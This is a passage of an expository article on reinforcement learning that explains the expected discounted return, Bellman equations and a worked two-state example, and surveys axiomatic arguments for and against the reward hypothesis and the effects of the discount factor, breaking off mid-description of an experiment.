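# The Expected Discounted Return as the Objective of Reinforcement Learning, and What Its Average over Start States Hides

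## What is a reinforcement learning agent asked to maximise?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program can learn by trial and error to make a series of decisions whose consequences may arrive much later. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to control robots, play Go and Atari games, and train language models.

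A reinforcement learning agent is usually trained to maximise the expected discounted return, which is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less, when it starts in a randomly chosen state. This quantity is written J(π), where π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. J(π) is a single number that averages over the possible start states, so it can be high even when the expected return from some of those states is low.

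### States, actions and rewards

The mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate it with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can. If it searches on a low battery, the battery may run out, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

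In general notation, s stands for a state and a for an action. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that the environment moves to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s, and the reward for that step is r(s,a,s′). For example, if the robot starts a search with a high battery, the battery stays high with probability α and drops to low with probability 1−α.

These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. Sutton and Barto treat it as a requirement that the description of the state include everything about the past that still makes a difference to the future. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose only input is a single camera image. Two identical images can correspond to different velocities, so the same action may lead to different places, and the image alone is not a Markov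 state.

Sutton and Barto count anything that the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, even though they are part of its body. The computation of the reward belongs there too, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot, because the reward defines the task.

A policy gives a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on one action per state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also allows policies that depend on the full history. He proves that, with finitely many states and actions and with discounting, these never do better than the best policy that depends only on the current state.

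An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory: a start state s₀, an action a₀, a reward r₀, a next state s₁, and so on. The start state comes from the start distribution ρ, which gives the probability ρ(s) that a trajectory begins in s.

Episodic tasks, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze, end in a terminal state. The next episode begins from a standard start state or a fresh draw from ρ, regardless of how the last one went. Continuing tasks, such as controlling an industrial process, have no natural end. The designer can sometimes choose which kind a task is. For example, Sutton and Barto describe a cart that has to keep a pole balanced. The designer can treat this as a series of episodes with a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, or as one unending task with a reward of −1 at each fall. The same formulas cover both kinds of task if we treat the end of an episode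 as a move into an extra state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero.

### A problem with two states

A problem smaller than the can-collecting robot's lets us work out every quantity by hand. It has two states, X and Y, and two actions, "stop" and "go".

- In X, "stop" pays 1 and ends the episode, while "go" pays 0 and leads to Y.
- In Y, "stop" pays 2 and ends the episode, while "go" pays 0 and ends it.

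Nothing in this environment is random. A deterministic policy is a pair of actions, the first for X and the second for Y. For example, (go, stop) means moving on from X and collecting the reward of 2 in Y.

### Return and value

The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and a value below 1 keeps the sum finite on an endless trajectory with bounded rewards. The two-state example uses γ = 0.9. An agent that starts in X, goes, and then stops in Y gets a return of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If it had started in Y, the reward of 2 would not have been discounted.

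The return is defined for a single trajectory, and it is random because the trajectory is. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows that policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) illustrates the difference with three trajectories that can follow from a state, with returns of 5, 10 and −5. The policy affects how often each trajectory occurs but not its return. One policy produces the three trajectories with frequencies 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the state's value is 0.5. Another produces them with frequencies 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the value is 7.5.

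Listing every trajectory soon becomes hopeless, but the return has a recursive shape that makes this unnecessary. Whatever follows the first reward is itself a return, one step later and with one factor of γ in front, so G₀ = r₀ + γG₁. Now take the expectation of both sides for an agent that starts in s. By the Markov property the expected value of G₁ depends only on the next state s′, where it equals V(s′). The result is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

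V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The value of a state is the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

Each of the n states has one such equation, which gives n linear equations in n unknowns, and for γ below 1 they have exactly one solution. The proof in Grand-Clément treats the right-hand side as an operation that turns one guess at V into another. Applying it to two different guesses shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its former size, so repeated application makes every starting guess converge to V. This algorithm is called iterative policy evaluation. In the two-state example, under (go, stop), it needs two passes. From a guess of zero everywhere, the first pass gives V(X) = 0 and V(Y) = 2, the second gives V(X) = 1.8 and V(Y) = 2, and after that nothing changes. Dynamic programming consists of methods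 that pass values back in this way from later states to earlier ones. The start distribution ρ does not appear in the Bellman equation, so a state's value does not depend on how often trajectories begin there.

Two further quantities compare actions. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and follows the policy from then on:

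Q(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Averaging Q(s,a) over the policy's action probabilities in state s gives V(s). The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than what the policy would do in state s on average.

Whether "go" in X improves on the policy depends on what the policy does one step later, in Y. Under (stop, stop), V(X) is 1, while going from X and then following the policy gives a return of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the advantage of "go" in X is 0.8. Under (stop, go), the agent gives up the 2 in Y, so the action value of "go" in X falls to 0 and its advantage to −1.

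### From many values to one number

V is a list with one entry per state, and two lists need not have an obvious winner. The start-state objective J(π) turns the list into a score. To define it, begin with the probability of a whole trajectory τ. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first lesson in its Spinning Up course, writes this probability as a product, which for a trajectory of two steps is

P(τ|π) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) P(s₂|s₁,a₁)

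with a further pair of factors for every further step. The three kinds of factor are the three sources of chance: the draw of the start state, the policy's random choices of action, and the environment's random transitions. J(π) is the expected return under these probabilities, so it averages over all three at once:

J(π) = E[G] = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The average can also proceed in two stages. First sort the trajectories by the state in which they begin. A share ρ(s) of them begins in s, and the expected return within that group is V(s) by definition. Weighting each group by its share gives

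J(π) = Σₛ ρ(s) E[G | s₀ = s] = Σₛ ρ(s) V(s)

When ρ(s) = 0, V(s) can't be defined by conditioning on the agent starting in s, because that never happens. Grand-Clément instead defines V(s) as the expected return of an agent placed in s, regardless of ρ. Such a state therefore still has a value, but that value has no weight in J.

A randomised policy in the two-state example shows the two stages of averaging. Suppose the agent always goes in X and tosses a fair coin in Y, and suppose X and Y are equally likely as start states. There are four possible trajectories, each with probability 1/4. Starting in X, the return is 1.8 if the coin comes up "stop" and 0 if it comes up "go". Starting in Y, the return is 2 or 0. The average of the four returns is 0.95. Averaging the returns for each start state first gives V(X) = 0.9 and V(Y) = 1, and the average of those is also 0.95.

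Authors write the objective in slightly different ways. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), a paper on planning, defines it as the expectation of V(s₁) over ρ, with s₁ as the first state instead of s₀. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as maximising V(s₀) for a given initial state. This is the case where ρ puts all its probability on one state, so J is that state's value and there is no average over start states.

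For the two-state example with equal start probabilities, J is the mean of V(X) and V(Y). The four deterministic policies come out as follows.

| Policy (action in X, action in Y) | V(X) | V(Y) | J(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (stop, stop) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (go, stop) | 1.8 | 2 | 1.9 |
| (stop, go) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (go, go) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Randomised policies cannot improve on the best of these. If the agent goes in X with probability p and stops in Y with probability q, then V(Y) = 2q and V(X) = 1 − p + 1.8pq, so

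J = ½ (1 − p + 1.8pq + 2q)

If either probability is fixed, J is a linear function of the other, so it is highest at one end of that probability's range. Larger problems are harder because products like pq involve more factors as the number of steps grows. Grand-Clément points out that, because of these products, the expected return need not be a concave function of the policy. Convex optimisation then no longer guarantees that a policy that no small change can improve is the best policy overall.

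### Two meanings of "optimal"

The word "optimal" has two meanings in this literature. OpenAI defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest J(π). Sutton and Barto call a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Grand-Clément uses "optimal" for a policy with the highest J and "uniformly optimal" for one that is best from every starting state.

An author's choice between them tends to match what the author includes in the definition of the problem. OpenAI lists ρ among the five components of an MDP, as it must, because computing J requires ρ. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, leave ρ out of the MDP and define the optimal policy by its value in all states at once. They introduce ρ later, partly to define a weighted value V(ρ), which is the same quantity as J. Bista also starts with a definition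 that omits ρ, remarks that some texts include it, and ranks policies by their values in every state.

Comparing two policies state by state can leave them unranked. The policy that goes in X and tosses a coin in Y has values of 0.9 and 1, while (stop, go) has values of 1 and 0. The first is slightly worse in X and much better in Y, so neither is at least as good as the other in both states. J ranks the first policy higher, at 0.95 against 0.5, but this ranking depends on ρ as well as on the policies. If more than 10 in 11 episodes began in X, (stop, go) would have the higher J, even though it collects nothing from Y.

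The policy (go, stop), however, has the highest J in the table and the highest value in both X and Y, so it is optimal in either sense. Any policy with the highest possible value in every state must also have the highest average, whatever the weights. It is less obvious when the policy with the highest J also has the highest value in every state.

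## Why an expected sum of rewards and not something else?

J(π) adds up discounted rewards along each trajectory and then averages over trajectories. A designer could instead want the policy with the best worst case, or the one most likely to pass some threshold. The usual justification for J is Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues for relaxing this assumption and two others.

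In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove which preferences the hypothesis fits, rather than confirming or refuting it. A later revision of the paper links to a version of the main theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The argument starts from a preference over histories. A history is a finite sequence of transitions, and a transition t is one observation together with the action the agent takes in response. Because chance affects which history occurs, the preference compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. The preference does not depend on the environment, which only limits the lotteries the agent can produce. One policy is better than another if, from some history length onwards, it always produces the preferred lottery.

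### Four axioms that give an expectation

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. Histories consisting of a single payment of 0, 10 or 21 euros can illustrate what these axioms require.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent. "I cannot compare them" is not an allowed answer.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
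- Independence: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies these axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) sketches how to construct u. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best gets a utility of 1. Suppose the worst is nothing and the best is 21 euros. By continuity, a sure 10 euros is as good as some chance p of 21 euros with nothing otherwise, and p becomes the utility of 10 euros. By independence, we can replace the 10 euros with that gamble in any larger lottery. The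 utility of the larger lottery is therefore the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

This explains the expectation in J, including the average over start states. Drawing s₀ from ρ is one more source of chance, and the independence axiom applies to it as to any other. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) therefore writes the utility of a policy from an uncertain start state as the weighted sum of its utilities from each state. A designer who judges a policy by its worst start state rejects the independence axiom.

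The four axioms do not account for the sum. The function u gives a number to each whole history, and nothing so far connects the number for a long history with the numbers for its parts. Bowling and colleagues point out that we can always manufacture a reward by taking differences:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h followed by the transition t. The intermediate terms cancel, so the differences along a history add up to u, but each difference depends on everything that happened before. Suppose the can-collecting robot should end up with exactly one can, so u is 1 for one can and 0 for any other number. The first can then earns 1, the second −1 and the third 0, although the robot does the same thing each time. A Markov reward depends only on the latest transition, so it cannot give the same transition different rewards. A history-dependent reward may also require more memory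 than the agent or an observer has.

### A fifth axiom that gives a reward for each step

A sum of per-step rewards requires some regularity in how an extra transition at the front changes the comparison between two histories. Bowling and colleagues call their condition temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, putting t in front of two lotteries A and B multiplies the gap between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1:

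u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

An axiom about preferences cannot mention u, however, so they move the negative terms across and divide by 1 + γ(t). Each side then becomes the utility of a gamble, and the axiom requires the designer to be indifferent between the two gambles:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B with probability γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A with probability γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))

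In the two-state example, let t be "go" in X, A be "stop" in Y, which has reward 2, and B be "go" in Y, which has reward 0. With γ = 0.9, the probabilities are 10/19 and 9/19. The first gamble gives a 10/19 chance of going from X and then stopping in Y, worth 1.8, and otherwise nothing. The second gives a 9/19 chance of stopping in Y immediately, worth 2, and otherwise nothing. Both have an expected utility of 18/19.

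The reward function now follows in four steps.

1. Take the utility function u from the first four axioms, and fix its zero point by giving the empty history ε a utility of 0.
2. Define the reward of a transition as the utility of the history that contains only that transition: r(t) = u(t).
3. Apply the fifth axiom with A equal to any history h and B equal to ε. Since the utility of a gamble is an average, [u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε)] / (1 + γ(t)) = [u(t) + γ(t)u(h)] / (1 + γ(t)).
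4. Multiply both sides by 1 + γ(t) and drop the term with u(ε), which is zero.

The result is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This has the same shape as the recursion for the return, G₀ = r₀ + γG₁. Applied repeatedly to a history of three transitions, it gives

u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

Conversely, any preference that ranks lotteries by the expected value of such a sum satisfies all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues call the two directions together the Markov Reward Theorem.

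The discount factor in this theorem can depend on the transition. If it is a constant below 1, u is the ordinary discounted return. If it is 1 everywhere, u is the undiscounted total. A value of 0 can mark the end of an episode. The discount factor can also reflect how long an action takes. If the designer discounts by 1% a minute, γ(t) is 0.99 for an action that takes one minute and about 0.90 for one that takes ten.

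These numbers come from the designer's preference. If a transition t happens twice in a row, the recursion gives u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t). Since r(t) = u(t), it follows that γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1 whenever u(t) is not zero. Bowling and colleagues use this formula in an algorithm that recovers the rewards and discounts from a designer's comparisons of gambles.

### Which preferences make the discount constant?

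The usual J has a single γ, which the five axioms do not guarantee. Pitis had already reached a similar conclusion in a different way. He considers preferences over pairs of a state and a policy followed from that state, and adds three axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. One makes the designer indifferent between policies that differ only in situations that never arise. Another, horizon continuity, makes the distant future matter less and less.

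The remaining axiom, dynamic consistency, gives the recursion. It requires the designer to rank the ways of continuing in the same order just before the agent takes action a in state s as just after. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero point and their unit. The utility beforehand must therefore be a constant plus a positive multiple of the expected utility afterwards:

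U(s, then a, then Π) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) E[U(s′, Π)]

Π is the policy the agent follows after action a. The factor Γ(s,a) converts between the units of the two moments, and the axioms don't require it to be the same for every state and action.

Pitis gives an example that no constant discount fits. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis assigns a utility of 50 to staying on the high path, 0 to staying on the middle path and 100 to staying on the low path, and he also assigns utilities to several routes with jumps. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the low path and the routes with jumps give staying high a utility of −30 and staying in the middle −20, which reverses their true order. He proves that every other constant γ below 1 also fails.

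Pitis allows Γ(s,a) to exceed 1 for some actions, as long as rewards are still discounted in the long run. Earlier work in economics ruled this out because, if the same state and action repeated forever, the utility of whatever follows would grow without bound. Pitis replies that a preference need not cover impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which a player keeps making the same opening move.

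Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one axiom to the original four, memorylessness, which says that the ranking of futures from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. The five axioms together yield u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number. To obtain a plain sum, they need a stronger axiom, additivity, which allows a change of past in one branch of a gamble even when the other branches differ.

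Their proof that additivity forces m(t) = 1 is short. An even gamble between h and ε is as good as an even gamble between ε and h. Additivity lets us put t in front of the first item on each side, so an even gamble between t·h and ε is as good as one between t and h. In utilities, this is r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) = 1 whenever u(h) is not zero. A plain sum can still reproduce the effect of a constant γ if each step has an extra 1 − γ chance of ending the episode.

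If temporal γ-indifference holds with the same number for every transition, then γ is a constant below 1. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) includes this version of the condition.

| Condition on preferences, besides the four axioms | Factor on future utility | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic consistency | Positive, may vary with state and action, may exceed 1 | Pitis |
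| Memorylessness | Positive, may vary with the transition, may exceed 1 | Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh |
| Temporal γ-indifference | From 0 to 1, may vary with the transition | Bowling and colleagues |
| Temporal γ-indifference with one γ for all transitions | The same γ everywhere | Shakerinava and colleagues |
| Additivity | 1 everywhere | Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh |

A constant γ does no harm if the agent finds the optimal policy. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1 there is exactly one reward function, R(s,a) = U\*(s,a) − γE[U\*(s′)], whose optimal values equal the true utilities U\* under the optimal policy. This reward function can still rank other policies in the wrong order, as with the two upper paths on the cliff, which matters whenever learning ends before the agent finds the optimal policy.

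### Goals that depend on what has already happened

Someone who prefers a sure 10 euros to an even chance of 0 or 21 gives up half a euro on average. This preference breaks none of the axioms and is consistent with maximising expected reward, because reward need not equal money. If the rewards for 0, 10 and 21 euros are 0, 0.6 and 1, the sure payment has a reward of 0.6 and the gamble has an expected reward of 0.5.

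The difficulty begins when payments arrive one after another and the designer cares about the total. Suppose utility is the square root of the total, which also favours the sure 10. After a first payment of 10, a further 10 adds 1.31 to the utility instead of the 3.16 it would add if it came first, a factor of 0.41. A further 21 adds 2.41 instead of 4.58, a factor of 0.52. The fifth axiom requires the same factor γ(t) for everything that follows the first payment, so this preference violates it.

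One family of risk-averse preferences, the exponential utilities, satisfies the fifth axiom. For example, if the utility of a total x is 1 − e^(−x/10), the sure 10 still has the higher expected utility, 0.63 to 0.44, and a payment of x multiplies the utility of everything after it by e^(−x/10). *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that, in undiscounted problems of limited length, dynamic programming on the original states can optimise only exponential utilities and their limiting case, the plain expected return.

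Ávila Pires and colleagues study objectives that depend on the whole probability distribution of the return. Many of these have the form E[f(G)], where f might measure the distance to a target or equal 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Such objectives satisfy the first four axioms but usually fail the fifth. Suppose the designer wants to maximize the chance of a total above 19 euros, and the agent's last choice is between the sure 10 and the gamble. An agent that already has 10 euros should take the sure payment and finish with 20, while an agent with nothing should gamble. If the state does not include the money so far, no policy that depends only on the state can do both.

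Defenders of the reward hypothesis reply that the state should then include it. Ávila Pires and colleagues add a quantity called the stock, c, which changes to (c + r)/γ after a reward of r. Dividing by γ keeps past rewards in the units of the current step, so that

c₀ + G₀ = γᵗ(cₜ + Gₜ)

The current state and stock therefore contain all the agent needs to know about the past. Ávila Pires and colleagues show how to design a reward function on this enlarged state that turns the objective back into ordinary expected reward. They also trained a single agent on the Atari game Pong that could reach various scores, each specified by the initial stock.

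Dynamic programming can fail when a task can go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, another gives no reward and changes nothing, and the designer wants to maximize the probability of a positive return. Delaying the reward by one more step never lowers this probability, so dynamic programming can settle on a policy that delays forever and never receives the reward.

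In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe goals in terms of policies. In one version, the designer divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a reward function expresses the goal if every acceptable policy has a higher start-state value than every unacceptable one. They prove that no Markov reward function can express some of these goals, and they give polynomial-time algorithms that either construct a suitable reward function or show that none exists.

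A small case shows how a goal can fail. Let an agent alternate between two states whatever it does, with actions 1 and 2 available in each. The designer accepts the two policies that take different actions in the two states and rejects the two that take the same action in both. With a constant γ, a policy that takes action a in the first state and b in the second has the start-state value

[r₁(a) + γr₂(b)] / (1 − γ²)

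where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in the two states. If we add the values of the two acceptable policies, each of the four possible rewards appears exactly once. The same is true for the two unacceptable policies, so the two sums are equal. Both acceptable policies therefore cannot beat both unacceptable ones.

Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom. The designer wants action 2 after action 1, and action 1 after action 2. A factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 can shrink a preference between two continuations but cannot reverse it. Memory of the previous action removes the problem. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a two-state environment and an ordering of its policies that no Markov reward can produce, but that a reward machine can produce by adding finite memory to the reward.

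Abel and colleagues give another kind of counterexample, in which the designer distinguishes between policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues do not count this distinction as a goal, since both policies produce identical histories. J does reflect the distinction if the start distribution gives that state nonzero probability.

The amount of memory required depends on the goal. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the least information that must be added to the state for problems of limited length. He merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good under every common plan for the future, and remain so after every common next step. The robot that should collect exactly one can therefore only has to remember whether it has collected none, one, or more than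 one.

Other goals require adding far more information to the state. Pitis uses a similar construction and warns that the new state space can be uncountably infinite even when the original is finite. In the extreme case, the state contains the entire history. Every preference that satisfies the first four axioms can then be expressed by a reward equal to the change in utility at each step. However, the agent never visits the same state twice, so it can't apply what it learned in a state on a later visit.

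### Goals that a larger state cannot repair

An expected sum of rewards satisfies the independence and continuity axioms no matter what the state contains, so adding memory to the state cannot make such a sum represent a goal that violates either axiom.

Conditional value-at-risk, a common measure in finance, is the average return over some worst fraction of cases. If that fraction is half, the sure 10 euros scores 10 and the even chance of 0 or 21 scores 0. Suppose each option is replaced with a coin toss between that option and a sure 0. Both new lotteries pay nothing at least half the time, so both score 0. The preference for the sure 10 disappears, which violates independence. Ávila Pires and colleagues can still optimise this measure in two stages. For any fixed initial stock, the problem is to maximise an ordinary expected utility, and an outer search finds the best initial stock.

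Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the return is penalized for its variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is large, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They say this violates the fifth axiom and recommend enlarging the state, which lets the agent follow the best policy. But a variance penalty also violates independence. With a penalty of three times the variance, a sure 1 scores 1 and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75. If each option is replaced by an even chance of that option or a sure 2, the scores become 0.75 and 1.19. The order has reversed, so no reward function on any state space can reproduce this ranking.

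Constraints have the same effect. A designer might want the highest income subject to an expected damage of at most 1. The designer then prefers an option with income 0 and damage 1 to one with income 5 and damage 2, because only the first is allowed. If each is mixed equally with an option that has no income and no damage, the preference reverses. The second mixture has expected income 2.5 and expected damage 1, so it is allowed, and it beats the first mixture, which has income 0. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained problems violate independence and continuity.

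Many reinforcement learning algorithms break independence by adding a bonus proportional to the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. If two actions are each worth 1 and the bonus equals the entropy, a fair coin toss between them is worth 1.69, but independence requires it to be worth 1. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) resolves the conflict by applying independence only to chance in the environment, and interprets the bonus as the value to the agent of being able to choose rather than having the same lottery imposed on it.

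Shakerinava and colleagues keep the independence axiom and drop continuity. They consider an outcome so bad that a lottery with any chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. Suppose one job safely pays 10 euros, and another pays 1,000 euros but has a one-in-a-billion chance of this catastrophe. The designer chooses the 10-euro job. Continuity would require some probability of catastrophe at which the two jobs are equally good. No such probability exists, because the 1,000-euro job is better at zero and worse at any probability above zero.

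Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still maximise an expected utility, but this utility consists of several numbers in order of priority. Such preferences are called lexicographic, because the numbers are compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. For a single catastrophic outcome, two numbers are enough. The designer first compares the probabilities of staying safe and, only if these are equal, the expected utilities given safety. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequences of events and obtain the familiar recursion, with a list of numbers as the reward and a matrix as the discount.

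Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, under a condition similar to γ < 1, finite lexicographic problems have a deterministic policy that is optimal from every start state. In constrained problems, the best stationary policy can depend on the start distribution and may have to choose actions at random. They attribute the difference to the independence axiom, which lexicographic goals satisfy but constrained goals violate.

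A defender of scalar rewards can answer that a very large penalty for catastrophe is enough. This is often true in a known environment with finitely many states and actions. Such an environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so the safest are safer than the rest by some definite margin, and a large enough penalty outweighs any gain in income. But the required penalty depends on the environment, so a penalty that works in one may fail in another. Lexicographic goals have a practical weakness too. If two policies differ even slightly in safety, the second number doesn't affect the choice between them. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such goals suit only cases where the designer would make no trade-off.

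In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a scalar Markov reward cannot express most multi-objective or risk-sensitive tasks. The same is true of most modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that rewards with several components can specify any set of acceptable deterministic policies. Completeness can also be disputed, since a designer may regard two values, such as justice and mercy, as incomparable.

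The reward hypothesis is much easier to defend if a goal only has to specify the best behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a reward of 1 for every action that matches a desired deterministic policy, and −1 for every other action, makes that policy optimal. But to write this reward, the designer must already know what the agent should do in every state. The reward also penalizes trivial and disastrous departures from the policy equally.

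Much of the appeal of Markov rewards is computational. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) observes that most of the history of reward functions has had little to do with which goals they can express. Researchers have valued them because they fit dynamic programming, which relies on the recursion that the fifth axiom provides.

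## What does the discount factor do to the objective?

In the axiomatic results of Pitis and of Bowling and colleagues, γ expresses the designer's preferences, but engineers rarely choose it on that basis. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *AdaGamma* that standard algorithms typically set γ to 0.99 or 0.995, whatever the task. The choice matters because γ has several unrelated effects, and a value that suits one can be wrong for another.

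### Four reasons to discount

The simplest reason to discount rewards is to keep their sum finite when there are infinitely many steps. Suppose one policy earns 1 on every step forever and another earns 2. Both total rewards are infinite, so we cannot use them to rank the policies. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 and 20. In general, if every reward is at most r_max in absolute value, every return is at most r_max/(1−γ) in absolute value.

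Discounting also makes dynamic programming converge. To find the best values, dynamic programming repeatedly applies the Bellman optimality operator, which has a maximum over actions where the Bellman equation for a fixed policy has an average:

(BV)(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

As in iterative policy evaluation, each sweep of value iteration shrinks the largest gap between two guesses at V to at most γ times its previous size, because choosing the best action cannot widen the gap. An operator with this property is called a contraction. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999. This argument fails at γ = 1, and Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that basic value iteration is then not guaranteed to converge.

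Economists, by contrast, discount because people prefer to have things sooner. Paul Samuelson used this kind of discounting in 1937, and Tjalling Koopmans derived impatience from axioms about preferences in 1960. Here γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ. If γ is 0.95 per year, a payment of 1 next year is worth 0.95 today, which would grow to 1 in a year at about 5.3% interest.

Finally, γ can stand for the chance that everything stops. Suppose the agent does not discount at all, but after each reward the episode ends with probability 1−γ, regardless of the state and of anything the agent has done. Let T be the number of rewards it collects. To collect rₜ the agent has to survive t of these draws, so P(T > t) = γᵗ. Now write the total as a sum over all t, with an indicator 1[T > t] that equals 1 while the episode is still running and 0 afterwards:

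E[r₀ + … + r_T₋₁] = E[Σₜ 1[T > t] rₜ] = Σₜ P(T > t) E[rₜ] = Σₜ γᵗ E[rₜ]

The second step holds because the stopping time is independent of the rewards of an uninterrupted trajectory. The right-hand side is the expected discounted return. In the two-state example, an agent that goes from X to Y has a 10% chance of stopping before it can act there, so its expected return is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the same as before.

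The equivalence holds only if the chance of ending is independent of the state and the action. A can-collecting robot, for example, is more likely to break down when it searches on a low battery. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a constant γ misrepresents endings that depend on the state or the action.

Dewanto and Gallagher separate environments with an inherent discount from those without one. A γ that reflects features of the task, such as interest rates or random breakdowns, belongs in the task's definition. When γ only keeps sums finite or speeds up convergence, it is part of the solution method, and changing it for convenience may change the answer.

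### How far ahead the agent looks

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is also the average number of rewards an agent would collect if the episode ended with probability 1−γ after each reward. Researchers call this number the effective horizon.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Weight of a reward 500 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% | practically 0 |
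| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 61% | 8% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.9998 | 5,000 | 98% | 90% |

Rewards beyond the horizon still count toward the return. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry only 63% of the total weight. If the reward is the same on every step, a share γ^τ of the return comes after step τ, and this share takes 459 steps to fall below 1%.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when episodes last longer than the horizon. Their agents adjusted the population size of a genetic algorithm while it solved a puzzle with n bits. Under a good policy, an episode took about 67 steps for n = 50 and about 150 for n = 100, so at γ = 0.99 the horizon was long enough for an episode of the smaller puzzle but not the larger one. The researchers tried five values of γ with two learning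 algorithms, the double deep Q-network (DDQN), which learns action values, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly.

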